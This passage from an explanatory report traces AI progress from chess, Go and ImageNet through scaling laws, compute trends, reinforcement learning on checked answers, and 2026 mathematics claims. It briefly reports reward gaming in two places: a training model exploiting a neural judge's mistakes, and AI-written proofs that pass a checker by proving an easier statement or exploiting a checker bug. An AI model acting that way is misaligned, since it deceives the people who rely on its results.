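But these ratings come mostly from programs playing each other, and Regan notes that such games don't connect to the human rating system. The 2020 program's lead over Magnus Carlsen's record human rating of 2882 is therefore only a rough guide to how it would do against him. Regan also sees gains flattening over time in his own ratings, which judge players by the quality of their moves. But his method distinguishes players less well above about 3000, so some of the flattening may come from the measurement.

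### Go: learning from search

The approach that worked in chess did much worse in Go. A typical position has more than 200 legal moves, and counting stones is a poor way to judge who is winning. A stone may be worthless or decisive depending on what happens on the far side of the board many moves later. People wrote Go programs from 1968 onwards, but for decades none came close to the best professionals.

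DeepMind's AlphaGo used neural networks in place of handwritten scoring. One network suggested promising moves, and another estimated the chance of winning from a position. DeepMind trained the move network on human games, then improved it through self-play, in which the program played against versions of itself. During a game, AlphaGo explored many possible continuations. It focused on moves that the network rated highly or that had turned out well in earlier continuations, but occasionally tried less-explored ones. It then played the move it had explored most often.

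In March 2016 AlphaGo won its match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, losing one game (Tyson, 2016). In May 2017 a later version beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player.

A version that DeepMind presented in October 2017, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It started with a network that played at random and improved through a repeating cycle:

1. The program plays against itself, running a search before every move.
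2. It records each position, how much of the search went to each possible move, and who eventually won.
3. Training adjusts the network to predict both the search's preferences and the winner.
4. The program plays new games with the improved network.

Suppose the network gives a move a 5% chance of being right. The search looks further ahead, finds that the move works well, and devotes 40% of its effort to it. Training then pushes the network's estimate towards 40%, so the next search in a similar position gives the move more weight from the start and can explore further past it. AlphaZero applied the same method to chess, shogi and Go, with a separately trained network for each game.

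Grace uses the October version to date when machines passed people at Go. It won 89 of 100 games against the May version, which had played Ke Jie, a gap of about 360 Elo points. She reasons that if the May version could beat Ke Jie in more than 11% of games, the October version would beat him in more than half. A win rate against a closely related program may not carry over to a human opponent, but the May version had beaten Ke Jie in a match, so the conclusion has a wide margin for error.

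Go programs passed human players through a new method more than through steady engineering. AlphaGo needed a great deal of computing power, and its components, including tree search, neural networks and reinforcement learning, already existed. But it replaced the handwritten scoring that had worked in chess with learned estimates of how good a position was. Progress didn't slow near the top of the human range. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie only sixteen months after the first reports, in January 2016, that it had beaten accomplished players.

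The new method seems to have been less essential in chess than in Go, where conventional programs had not passed the best people. AI Impacts puts AlphaZero's 2017 chess rating at just below 3500, read from a small and unclear graph, and conventional programs had reached similar ratings by 2019. The comparison is rough because the ratings come from different tests.

According to Kotaku Australia, AlphaStar also learned first by watching human players and then by playing against itself to find weaknesses in its strategies.

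### ImageNet: large networks and a small human baseline

ImageNet is a large collection of images that people have sorted into categories. In an annual contest that began in 2010, a program had to assign each image to one of 1,000 categories, such as a particular breed of dog. It could make five guesses per image, and AI Impacts counts an answer as correct if any of them is right.

Earlier systems relied on features that researchers designed by hand, such as measures of colour and texture, whereas a deep network learns its own features. Its first layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these into shapes and objects. Training adjusts the parameters much as in pretraining, except that the network predicts an image's label instead of the next piece of text. This training only works well with many labelled examples, and ImageNet provided more than a million.

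AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image* (2020) puts the lowest error rate at 28.2% in 2010. In 2012 a deep network called AlexNet cut it to 15.3%. By 2015 a Microsoft network with 152 layers, compared with AlexNet's eight, had an error rate of about 4.5%. Networks that deep had been hard to train until Microsoft's researchers added shortcuts that carry information past some of the layers.

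Machines passed people in image recognition through both a change of method and engineering. A deep network first won the contest in 2012, but the basic design was much older. LeNet, a well-known example, dates from 1998. Since then, researchers had gained more labelled data and faster graphics chips. After 2012, most of the gains came from making the same kind of network deeper and easier to train.

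The evidence for human performance is much weaker. To estimate the untrained level, AI Impacts' researchers tried the task themselves and asked a few friends to do the same. The five participants had no time limit, and their median accuracy was 81% (an error rate of 19%).

The trained level comes from two people who had studied the categories and practised on a few hundred images. The better of the two then classified 1,500 test images with an error rate of 5.1%, compared with 6.8% on the same images for GoogLeNet, a leading network at the time. The famous human benchmark is therefore one person's score. With 1,500 images, chance could easily shift that score by a percentage point in either direction, so the 4.5% error rate reached in 2015 is not clearly better. Hardly anyone has a reason to practise this task for years, so nobody knows how well a talented person could do after that much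 practice.

Error rates on ImageNet kept falling after machines passed the human score, and *AI Performance on Human Tasks* reports that Microsoft reached 3.6% in December 2015. Progress continued more slowly up to 2020, but this is weak evidence of a barrier at the human level, because an error rate can't fall below zero and about 6% of ImageNet's labels are wrong.

People and programs also made different mistakes. People confused similar breeds of dog or didn't know that a category existed, while the 2015 program that first beat the human score failed more often when an image required context or abstract understanding. A program could therefore beat the human score largely by recognizing more breeds of dog, and still be worse than people at interpreting an ordinary scene.

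### From single tasks to general ability

Machines passed the best human performance in chess, Go and image classification by different methods, which is fairly good evidence that it was not a barrier in those tasks. If general ability behaves the same way, we should expect AI systems that reach the human level to continue past it.

Chess turned out to be a task that a machine could master without the general abilities people use to play it. Deep Blue beat the world champion but couldn't do anything else. AI Impacts notes that some people had long regarded skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence.

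Board games are unusually easy to isolate because the rules are short and fixed, both players can see the whole position, and a computer can simulate the game perfectly. Feedback is also easy to get, since a program can play millions of games against itself and the result of each one is certain. Feedback for image classification took more work because people had to label the pictures, but they only had to do it once. Diagnosis is harder still because the right answer may itself be the pooled opinion of several experts. In mathematics, where machines passed people more recently, feedback is again easy to get because software can check proofs. A manager's decision to enter a new market might take years to prove right or wrong, and nobody can replay it with a different choice.

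The selection of tasks makes the record look more encouraging than it should. AI Impacts' question covered only "intellectual skills where machines have surpassed humans", which left out tasks where machines were still behind. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* covered a wider range and reported that machines were still worse than people at handling physical objects, apart from some specific tasks. Researchers also choose tasks that suit their methods. Jonathan Schaeffer, who created Chinook, told Discover in *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* that he had always worked with games "because the rules of games are easy, and they're fun".

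Selection affects the durations too. Computers have existed for less than a century, so a list of completed crossings can't yet include one that takes 150 years. The average completed crossing is therefore likely to be shorter than the average across all tasks. AGI requires human-level performance on most cognitive tasks, not only those that machines master first, so its date depends on some of the slower crossings, which the historical record may omit.

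## Measured trends: what more computing power and better algorithms have bought

The history of games and image recognition shows when AI passed human ability at those tasks, but it gives no formula for projecting the next crossing. For language models, researchers have a formula that predicts how well a model will do at its pretraining task from the model's size and the amount of text it learns from.

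### What a scaling law predicts

The best-known scaling law comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues. In 2022 they trained over 400 transformers, ranging from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the results:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The loss measures prediction error. To calculate it, researchers look up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm, and average the results. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. E is the error that would remain at any scale, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows.

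The published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a chart, then refitted the formula. Hoffmann's fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged errors that it should have summed. The reported margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The published constants also implied that a model should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann's team had used 20 for its own large model, Chinchilla, which agrees with the corrected constants.

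Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, so at that ratio it trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, and the best way to use ten times as much compute is to multiply each by about 3.16. The last two rows of the table show the results of both versions of the formula for that increase.

| | Original constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
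| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.3392 | 482.01 and 0.3478 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.2849 | 2085.43 and 0.3658 |
| Predicted loss for Chinchilla | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| Predicted loss with ten times the compute | 1.854 | 1.921 |

With the corrected constants, ten times the compute lowers the model-size term from 0.081 to 0.055 and the data term from 0.075 to 0.049. This reduces the total loss by less than 3%, but it removes about a third of the loss that scale can remove. The model's typical probability for the right token (a geometric average) rises from 13.9% to 14.6%, and the formula's upper limit is 16.2%. Another tenfold increase in compute would remove about a third of the remaining reducible loss.

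The formula's predictions are more trustworthy than its individual constants. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a test of methods for fitting scaling laws, found that this type of formula extrapolated losses better than a simpler curve, but could fit the data without recovering the true constants. The estimated floor deserves particular caution, since it rose from 1.69 to 1.82 when Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the same kind of data. Genewein and colleagues write that scaling laws have predicted well over a limited range, but that some simple ones have broken down.

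### From prediction error to abilities

We can't tell from a lower loss what new things a model can do. Loss is an average over all tokens, and a token that requires difficult reasoning has the same weight as a comma. Suppose a worked solution of 1,000 tokens ends with a one-token answer. If a model's probability for that answer rose from 10% to 90%, the model would be much better at mathematics, but the change would lower its average loss on the solution by only about 0.002.

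Some abilities have seemed to "emerge" suddenly, with small models scoring near zero on a task and larger ones doing much better. According to Genewein and colleagues, recent analyses suggest that at least some of these jumps come from how researchers score the task. For example, a problem might have ten steps and earn credit only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time, independently, solves the whole problem 0.1% of the time. At 80% per step it solves 11% of problems, and at 95% it solves 60%. If researchers gave credit for each step, they would see gradual progress.

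This explanation makes the jumps less mysterious but not much easier to forecast. Someone who needs a complete program can't use one that is 80% right, so for that person the ability still arrives quickly. To predict when it will arrive, a forecaster would have to know which steps the task requires and how fast each is improving. Explaining some jumps this way also doesn't rule out that others are real discontinuities.

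### Effective compute and its uncertainty

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year. They combine three trends, estimating that computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year, spending on hardware by 2.5, and algorithmic efficiency by 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10.

The first two factors are fairly well supported. The hardware trend goes back six decades, and the spending trend covers the last ten years. The product of the two factors, 3.75, is close to the measured growth in the compute used for the largest training runs, which is about fourfold a year.

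The algorithmic factor is much less certain. Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate of 6 times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece from a research organisation that tracks AI trends, gives a best guess of 10 and an 80% range of 2 to 50. Epoch AI's guess also counts gains from better data and the training stages after pretraining. With the other two factors unchanged, the total would be 7.5 times a year at the low end, 37.5 at the best guess and almost 190 at the high end. Over three years, growth of 7.5 times a year would multiply effective compute by about 400, and growth of 37.5 times a year would multiply it by more than 50,000.

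To estimate this factor, researchers usually look for models that reach the same score with less training compute. In one Epoch AI example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did substantially better on a knowledge test than the much older GPT-3, although both used the same amount of training compute. This suggests an improvement of 2 to 5 times a year. But developers often don't disclose their training compute, and most benchmarks become too easy before researchers can use them to measure a long trend. Published estimates for pretraining, including their margins of error, range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. Some assume that every developer has equally good algorithms at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, one prominent estimate could be too high and the true growth rate as much as nine times slower.

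Tenfold growth in effective compute also doesn't mean tenfold growth in ability. In the scaling law above, a tenfold increase lowered the loss by only 0.05. Genewein and colleagues think that continued exponential growth in effective compute could make abilities grow linearly, exponentially, or at some rate in between.

### Many small improvements or a few large ones

If better algorithms come from many small improvements, incremental engineering has worked well so far and could plausibly keep working. The same smooth trend could stop, however, if the improvements come from rare inventions and the gains from the latest one are exhausted.

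Genewein and colleagues hold that efficiency has improved mainly through many incremental changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer. They cite a survey by Ding and colleagues, *The Efficiency Spectrum of Large Language Models* (2023), which covers methods for using data and for designing, training and running networks. The survey is good evidence that many improvements exist, but not that they produced most of the gains.

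*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) describes a 2013 review in which Grace found that algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as hardware to progress in several areas, including chess, Go and physics simulation. The algorithmic gains came mostly from incremental improvements that formed a fairly smooth curve. Grace considered the estimates optimistic because people notice and measure the problems that are progressing fast.

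In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions had made language model pretraining more efficient. They started from an earlier estimate that it had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

In the first set of experiments, the researchers changed one component of a small transformer at a time, such as the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), and measured how much compute the model needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. The gains also overlapped, so a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times more efficient, although multiplying the separate results, including the switch to the transformer itself, had predicted 21.7 times. Adding estimates from other studies for improvements they hadn't tested brought the total to about 76-fold, far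 short of 22,000-fold.

To test whether the gains grew with scale, they then trained transformers of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The small improvements made to transformers after 2017 saved about the same percentage of compute at every size.

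Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the larger training runs of 2023. At that scale, they estimate that replacing LSTMs with early transformers gave a 352-fold gain. They attribute a further 3.7-fold gain to Hoffmann's finding that developers had been building models too large for their training data. They estimate the total gain from all changes at 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, where gains that multiply can be added, these two changes account for 88% of the total, and the transformer alone for 72%.

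As Epoch AI points out about an earlier version of the paper, it extrapolates from small experiments to about 100,000 times as much compute. A better-tuned LSTM might also narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues largely left better data and the reinforcement learning behind many recent advances out of their experiments. Their total is also 6.5 times smaller than the estimate they set out to explain.

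Better data may explain much of the rest. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models using different combinations of published model recipes and public text collections, with one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At their largest compute budget, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together, they reduced it by a factor of about 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years. Multiplying the two separate factors would give 44, so these gains seem to overlap too.

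The two studies are compatible because they cover different changes. Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so they couldn't measure the gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers. Gundlach and colleagues measured prediction error on a fixed kind of text, a measure poorly suited to detecting the benefits of better training text. Patel and Han also caution that small models benefit especially from clean data, and that many model improvements were valuable because they made very large training runs possible.

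These results suggest that incremental engineering depends more on past inventions than the smooth trend implies. The transformer was a new design, and developers then spent years getting better results from it by training larger versions and improving their data. That work was a considerable success, but it doesn't show that small changes alone could have produced the same gains from an LSTM.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the starting point. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, developers train ever-larger transformers with one added improvement that always halves the compute required. Their efficiency grows 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM increases with scale, but it doesn't grow at all when measured against an ordinary transformer.

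### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Loss doesn't measure useful abilities, and individual benchmarks stop being informative once most models score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks on one scale to avoid both problems. It can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark if other models were tested on both of their benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the approach, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an initial version with nearly 40 benchmarks.

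As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the calculation gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. A statistical program estimates all the values together from the benchmark scores, without using release dates or compute. Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

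Steady progress can also look sudden on tests with steep slopes. The ARC-AGI visual puzzles and a machine-learning test called WeirdML have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4 points. But a model needs to gain only about 13 points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, compared with about 35 on WeirdML.

Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. At that rate, models would take less than a year to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and two and a half years to do so on WeirdML. The table lists some of the models that set new highs.

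| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both released in July 2026, scored 161.6 and 161.1. Their uncertainty intervals overlap too much to tell which of these top models ranks higher, but scores have risen since 2024 by much more than the uncertainty.

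Non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year. They set their last record in February 2025, when GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, so the two rates mostly describe different periods. Even so, the faster growth began with reasoning models, which add reinforcement learning and more test-time compute to a pretrained network. This is good evidence that extending the present method can raise scores across many benchmarks. It is weaker evidence about general ability, because developers can optimize for particular benchmarks, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and the index doesn't measure abilities that none of its benchmarks test.

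No number on the scale marks human ability. Epoch AI chose 130 and 150 for convenience, and the scale has no maximum. Adding people's scores wouldn't establish a human level, because people and AI models find different tests hard. The average person scores 64.2% on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which the formula for ARC-AGI would convert to an index of about 148, just below GPT-5's. The same person might score close to zero on an advanced mathematics benchmark, which would imply a far lower index. Any single human level would therefore depend on which people took which tests and how much weight each test received.

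### Limits on data, money, chips and power

Under Hoffmann's recipe, data must grow with the square root of compute. A model with 1,000 times Chinchilla's compute would need about 32 times its data, or 44 trillion tokens. Developers often use far more, because a smaller model trained for longer costs less to run. According to Patel and Han, they use up to 100 times the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters. Genewein and colleagues note that models are growing faster than the supply of new text, which is why a shortage of high-quality text is expected. Cleaning existing text can't make up the difference indefinitely, since most of the collections Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of web pages.

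Developers can also train models on text that other models generate (synthetic data). The risk is "model collapse", in which each generation of models loses some of the variety in the original data. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and a model trained on these documents writes 1,000 new ones, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of mentioning it. There is a 37% chance that none of the new documents will mention the disease. In that case, a second model trained only on them would learn nothing about it, and neither would any model trained only on the second model's output.

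Developers can avoid model collapse by keeping the original data and selecting the best generated text. Genewein and colleagues cite several successful methods of this kind. Synthetic data can also greatly reduce the compute needed for training. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that learned from a larger model's output and kept 97% of its capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. But DistilBERT didn't surpass the larger model, so the example doesn't show that synthetic data can replace new human text in training frontier models.

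Reinforcement learning and simulations could supply other data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow AI progress but probably not stop it from accelerating.

Money may be a tighter limit. If hardware spending grew 2.5-fold a year, a developer that spent $10 billion would spend nearly $1 trillion five years later. Few organisations could afford that unless AI had begun to bring in comparable sums.

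Chip factories also need time to expand. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) guessed that AI chips used about 15% of the world's chip-making capacity in May 2025, which left room for fewer than three doublings before AI would need all of it. It expected growth in compute to slow around 2029, because of limits on either investment or factories, and AI progress to slow perhaps two or three years after that. AI's share of chip-making capacity has presumably risen since the paper's estimate.

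Electricity poses a similar problem. If its power use grew as fast as its spending, a developer using one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, would need almost 100 gigawatts in five years. More efficient chips would reduce that figure. Genewein and colleagues list energy and suitable sites for data centres as possible bottlenecks, but they see investment in power generation and gigawatt-scale computing sites as a reason to think growth could continue until at least 2030.

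If spending on hardware stopped growing while the other two trends continued, effective compute would still grow 4.5 times a year. That figure assumes that the gains from better algorithms don't depend on larger budgets, which results from Gundlach and colleagues call into question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a better algorithm brings no further benefit until developers have enough training compute to use it, which would make the slowdown much sharper. But Epoch AI notes that models improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data, so progress would be unlikely to stop as soon as budgets stopped growing.

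## Training experiments: learning from checkable answers, and the case of mathematics

The faster progress since 2024 began with reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked. This training avoids the limit that human ability places on learning by imitation. Mathematics is the best field for testing how much this training can improve a model, because software can check a proof of a statement that no person has proved.

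### How a model learns from checked answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually detailed account of the method when it released its model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Training starts from a pretrained model and repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several complete answers to the same problem, each with its own chain of reasoning.
2. A program checks every answer. For a mathematics problem it compares the final result with the known one, and for a programming problem it runs the code against tests.
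3. The training program compares each answer with the rest of its group. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.
4. It then adjusts the parameters so that answers with a positive result become more likely and answers with a negative result less likely. Limits on each adjustment keep the model from changing too abruptly.

Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1.7 for each right answer and −0.6 for each wrong one. If the model had been right seven times, each right answer would get only +0.4, so a rare success changes the model more than a routine one. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every score equals the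 average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

The checker grades only the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as sound reasoning. Over many problems, though, habits such as double-checking a calculation appear more often in attempts that reach the right answer than in those that don't, so training strengthens them.

DeepSeek trained one version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it worked examples. During training, its success rate on a single attempt at 2024 AIME competition problems rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised the rate to 86.7%. The model also began to write longer answers and recheck its work. Its answers mixed languages and were hard to read, so DeepSeek added worked examples and further training stages for R1. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to judge answers to the reasoning tasks,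 because a model in training can learn to exploit such a judge's mistakes.

### New ability or greater reliability

It is unclear how much of this improvement is new ability. The training might only make a model more consistent at things it could already do now and then. To find out, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

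pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers average this over all the problems in a benchmark. Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves each of ten problems 10% of the time. After training, it solves seven of them 90% of the time and never solves the other three.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 63% |
| 10 | 65% | 70% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 70% |

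The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one good answer, but with enough attempts the base model solves more problems.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They tested several families of models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher when k was small, and the base models scored higher when it was large. The base models could already produce the chains of reasoning that the trained models used. They concluded that the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve, but found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, could add new patterns of reasoning.

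Large values of k can make the base model look more capable than it is. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. But guessing doesn't explain the programming results well, because those answers have to pass tests.

Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia replied in *ProRL* (2025) that most experiments had stopped training too early. They trained a small model of 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles as well as mathematics and code. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the starting model failed however many attempts it had. When both models had many attempts, the gains were largest on tasks where the starting model was weak, and small or absent on much of the mathematics, where it was already strong. The starting model had learned from DeepSeek-R1's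 answers, so it may already have had some of the ability but needed practice to use it.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also disagrees with Yue and colleagues. A curriculum controls which problems a model sees at each stage, typically starting with easier ones. This could help because the model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 answers contains a correct one only 1.6% of the time. Practice on easier problems might raise the success rate to one in 20, and then more than half of the groups would contain a correct answer.

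The two sides are partly arguing over what counts as new. A language model gives almost every text some probability, so a base model could in principle write any proof by luck. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It would complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raised the success rate per step to 95%, the model would complete it 36% of the time. The base model could already get each step right some of the time, but in practice the ability to write the whole proof is new. The results of Yue and colleagues are therefore good evidence about what short training runs did to the models of early 2025, but much weaker evidence of a permanent limit on what such training can achieve. Frontier developers now use far more of their computing power for reinforcement learning than they did then.

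### From competitions to open problems

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, write full proofs for six problems. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems reached the silver-medal level, working from problems translated into a formal language and taking days on some of them. In 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold, and wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. Later, a system called AxiomProver solved 8 of the 12 problems in the Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates, while the competition was under way, according to the news page of Lean, a programming language for writing and checking proofs.

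FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, uses harder questions whose answers a program can check. The best score on its top level, Tier 4, was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026 the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a set of 43 problems. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch AI published a corrected set in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Even if every flawed problem had been impossible, a perfect solver would have scored about 58% on the old version, so the corrections explain little of the rise. A more serious limitation is that each question has an answer its author already knew, and a model can sometimes find the answer without being able to prove it.

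Open problems remove that limitation. Many of the early successes were on questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and people did much of the work. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), presented one case in *Lean* in which the mathematicians Alexeev and Mixon resolved a problem for which Erdős had offered $1,000 and used ChatGPT to write the machine-checkable version of the proof. By October 2026, seven specialists in formal proof were calling AI "remarkably good at proving theorems" in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026).

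### What AI systems have proved, and who has checked it

A proof in Lean is computer code. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier steps and the axioms of logic. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, because a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another.

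Code that passes the check may still not prove what its author claims, especially if an AI system wrote it. It might prove an easier statement or exploit a flaw in the checker. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, notes that Lean has had a dangerous bug of the second kind and recommends tests for AI-generated proofs. The table shows the status of the four largest claims in early December 2026.

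| Claim | Lean version | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 8 September: a fluid pushed by an outside force can reach infinite speed | Yes | Clay Mathematics Institute calls the problem "apparently" settled and is still evaluating it |
| OpenAI, 6 October: 722 manuscripts on 372 problems | Some Lean code for about 45% | Three withdrawn; systematic tests of the Lean code not done by mid-November |
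| Alpöge with Claude, 20 November: the Riemann hypothesis | Yes, 17 million lines | Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof |
| Buckmaster and Alpöge with AI, 20 November: a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force | No complete check possible yet | Data needed for a key step still missing when they posted the paper |

The fluid results concern the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers use to model the flow of liquids and gases. Mathematicians want to know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time (a "blowup"). The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving it.

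In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI announced a blowup. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, the fluid forms a vortex that spirals in towards a point while stretching along its axis. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem at once and reached the solution after 88 hours. Writing and checking the Lean version took another 17 hours.

The outside force makes the problem easier because a mathematician can choose a motion first and then work out which force would produce it. The hard part is keeping the force smooth while the speed goes to infinity. In OpenAI's solution, the huge terms in the equations cancel and leave a smooth force. The prize rules allow such a force, but the result left open whether a fluid can blow up without one.

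Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, lists the forced blowup among theorems with a formal proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) is more cautious and describes the evaluation as "deliberately unhurried". Credit is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had released AI-assisted results on related equations hours before OpenAI's announcement. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had drawn on drafts the pair kept in its coding tool. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen the work before it was released, and said an internal investigation had ruled out any influence through training.

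The 722 manuscripts are better evidence of breadth. OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The manuscripts cover 372 groups of results, about 9% of the number of problems, but this isn't an exact success rate because some solutions are partial. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve approximately.

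Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on it. None of the three had a Lean version. The company also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* quotes a representative as saying that about half the results were released without full verification. The collection is strong evidence that the model can solve some open problems in many fields, but the number of correct solutions is unknown.

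The Riemann hypothesis is the most thoroughly checked of the major results. Proposed in 1859, it is the conjecture that the inputs at which the zeta function equals zero all lie on a single line, apart from a known set of exceptions. The positions of these inputs determine how much the number of primes below a given value differs from the standard estimate.

Alpöge released his proof on 20 November. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly the expert-vetted version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Several proof-checking kernels then accepted the proof. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false argument, provided that standard set theory is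 sound.

The code also proves a broader version of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function. Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked this part and found that its main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The proof does not cover every version of the generalised hypothesis.

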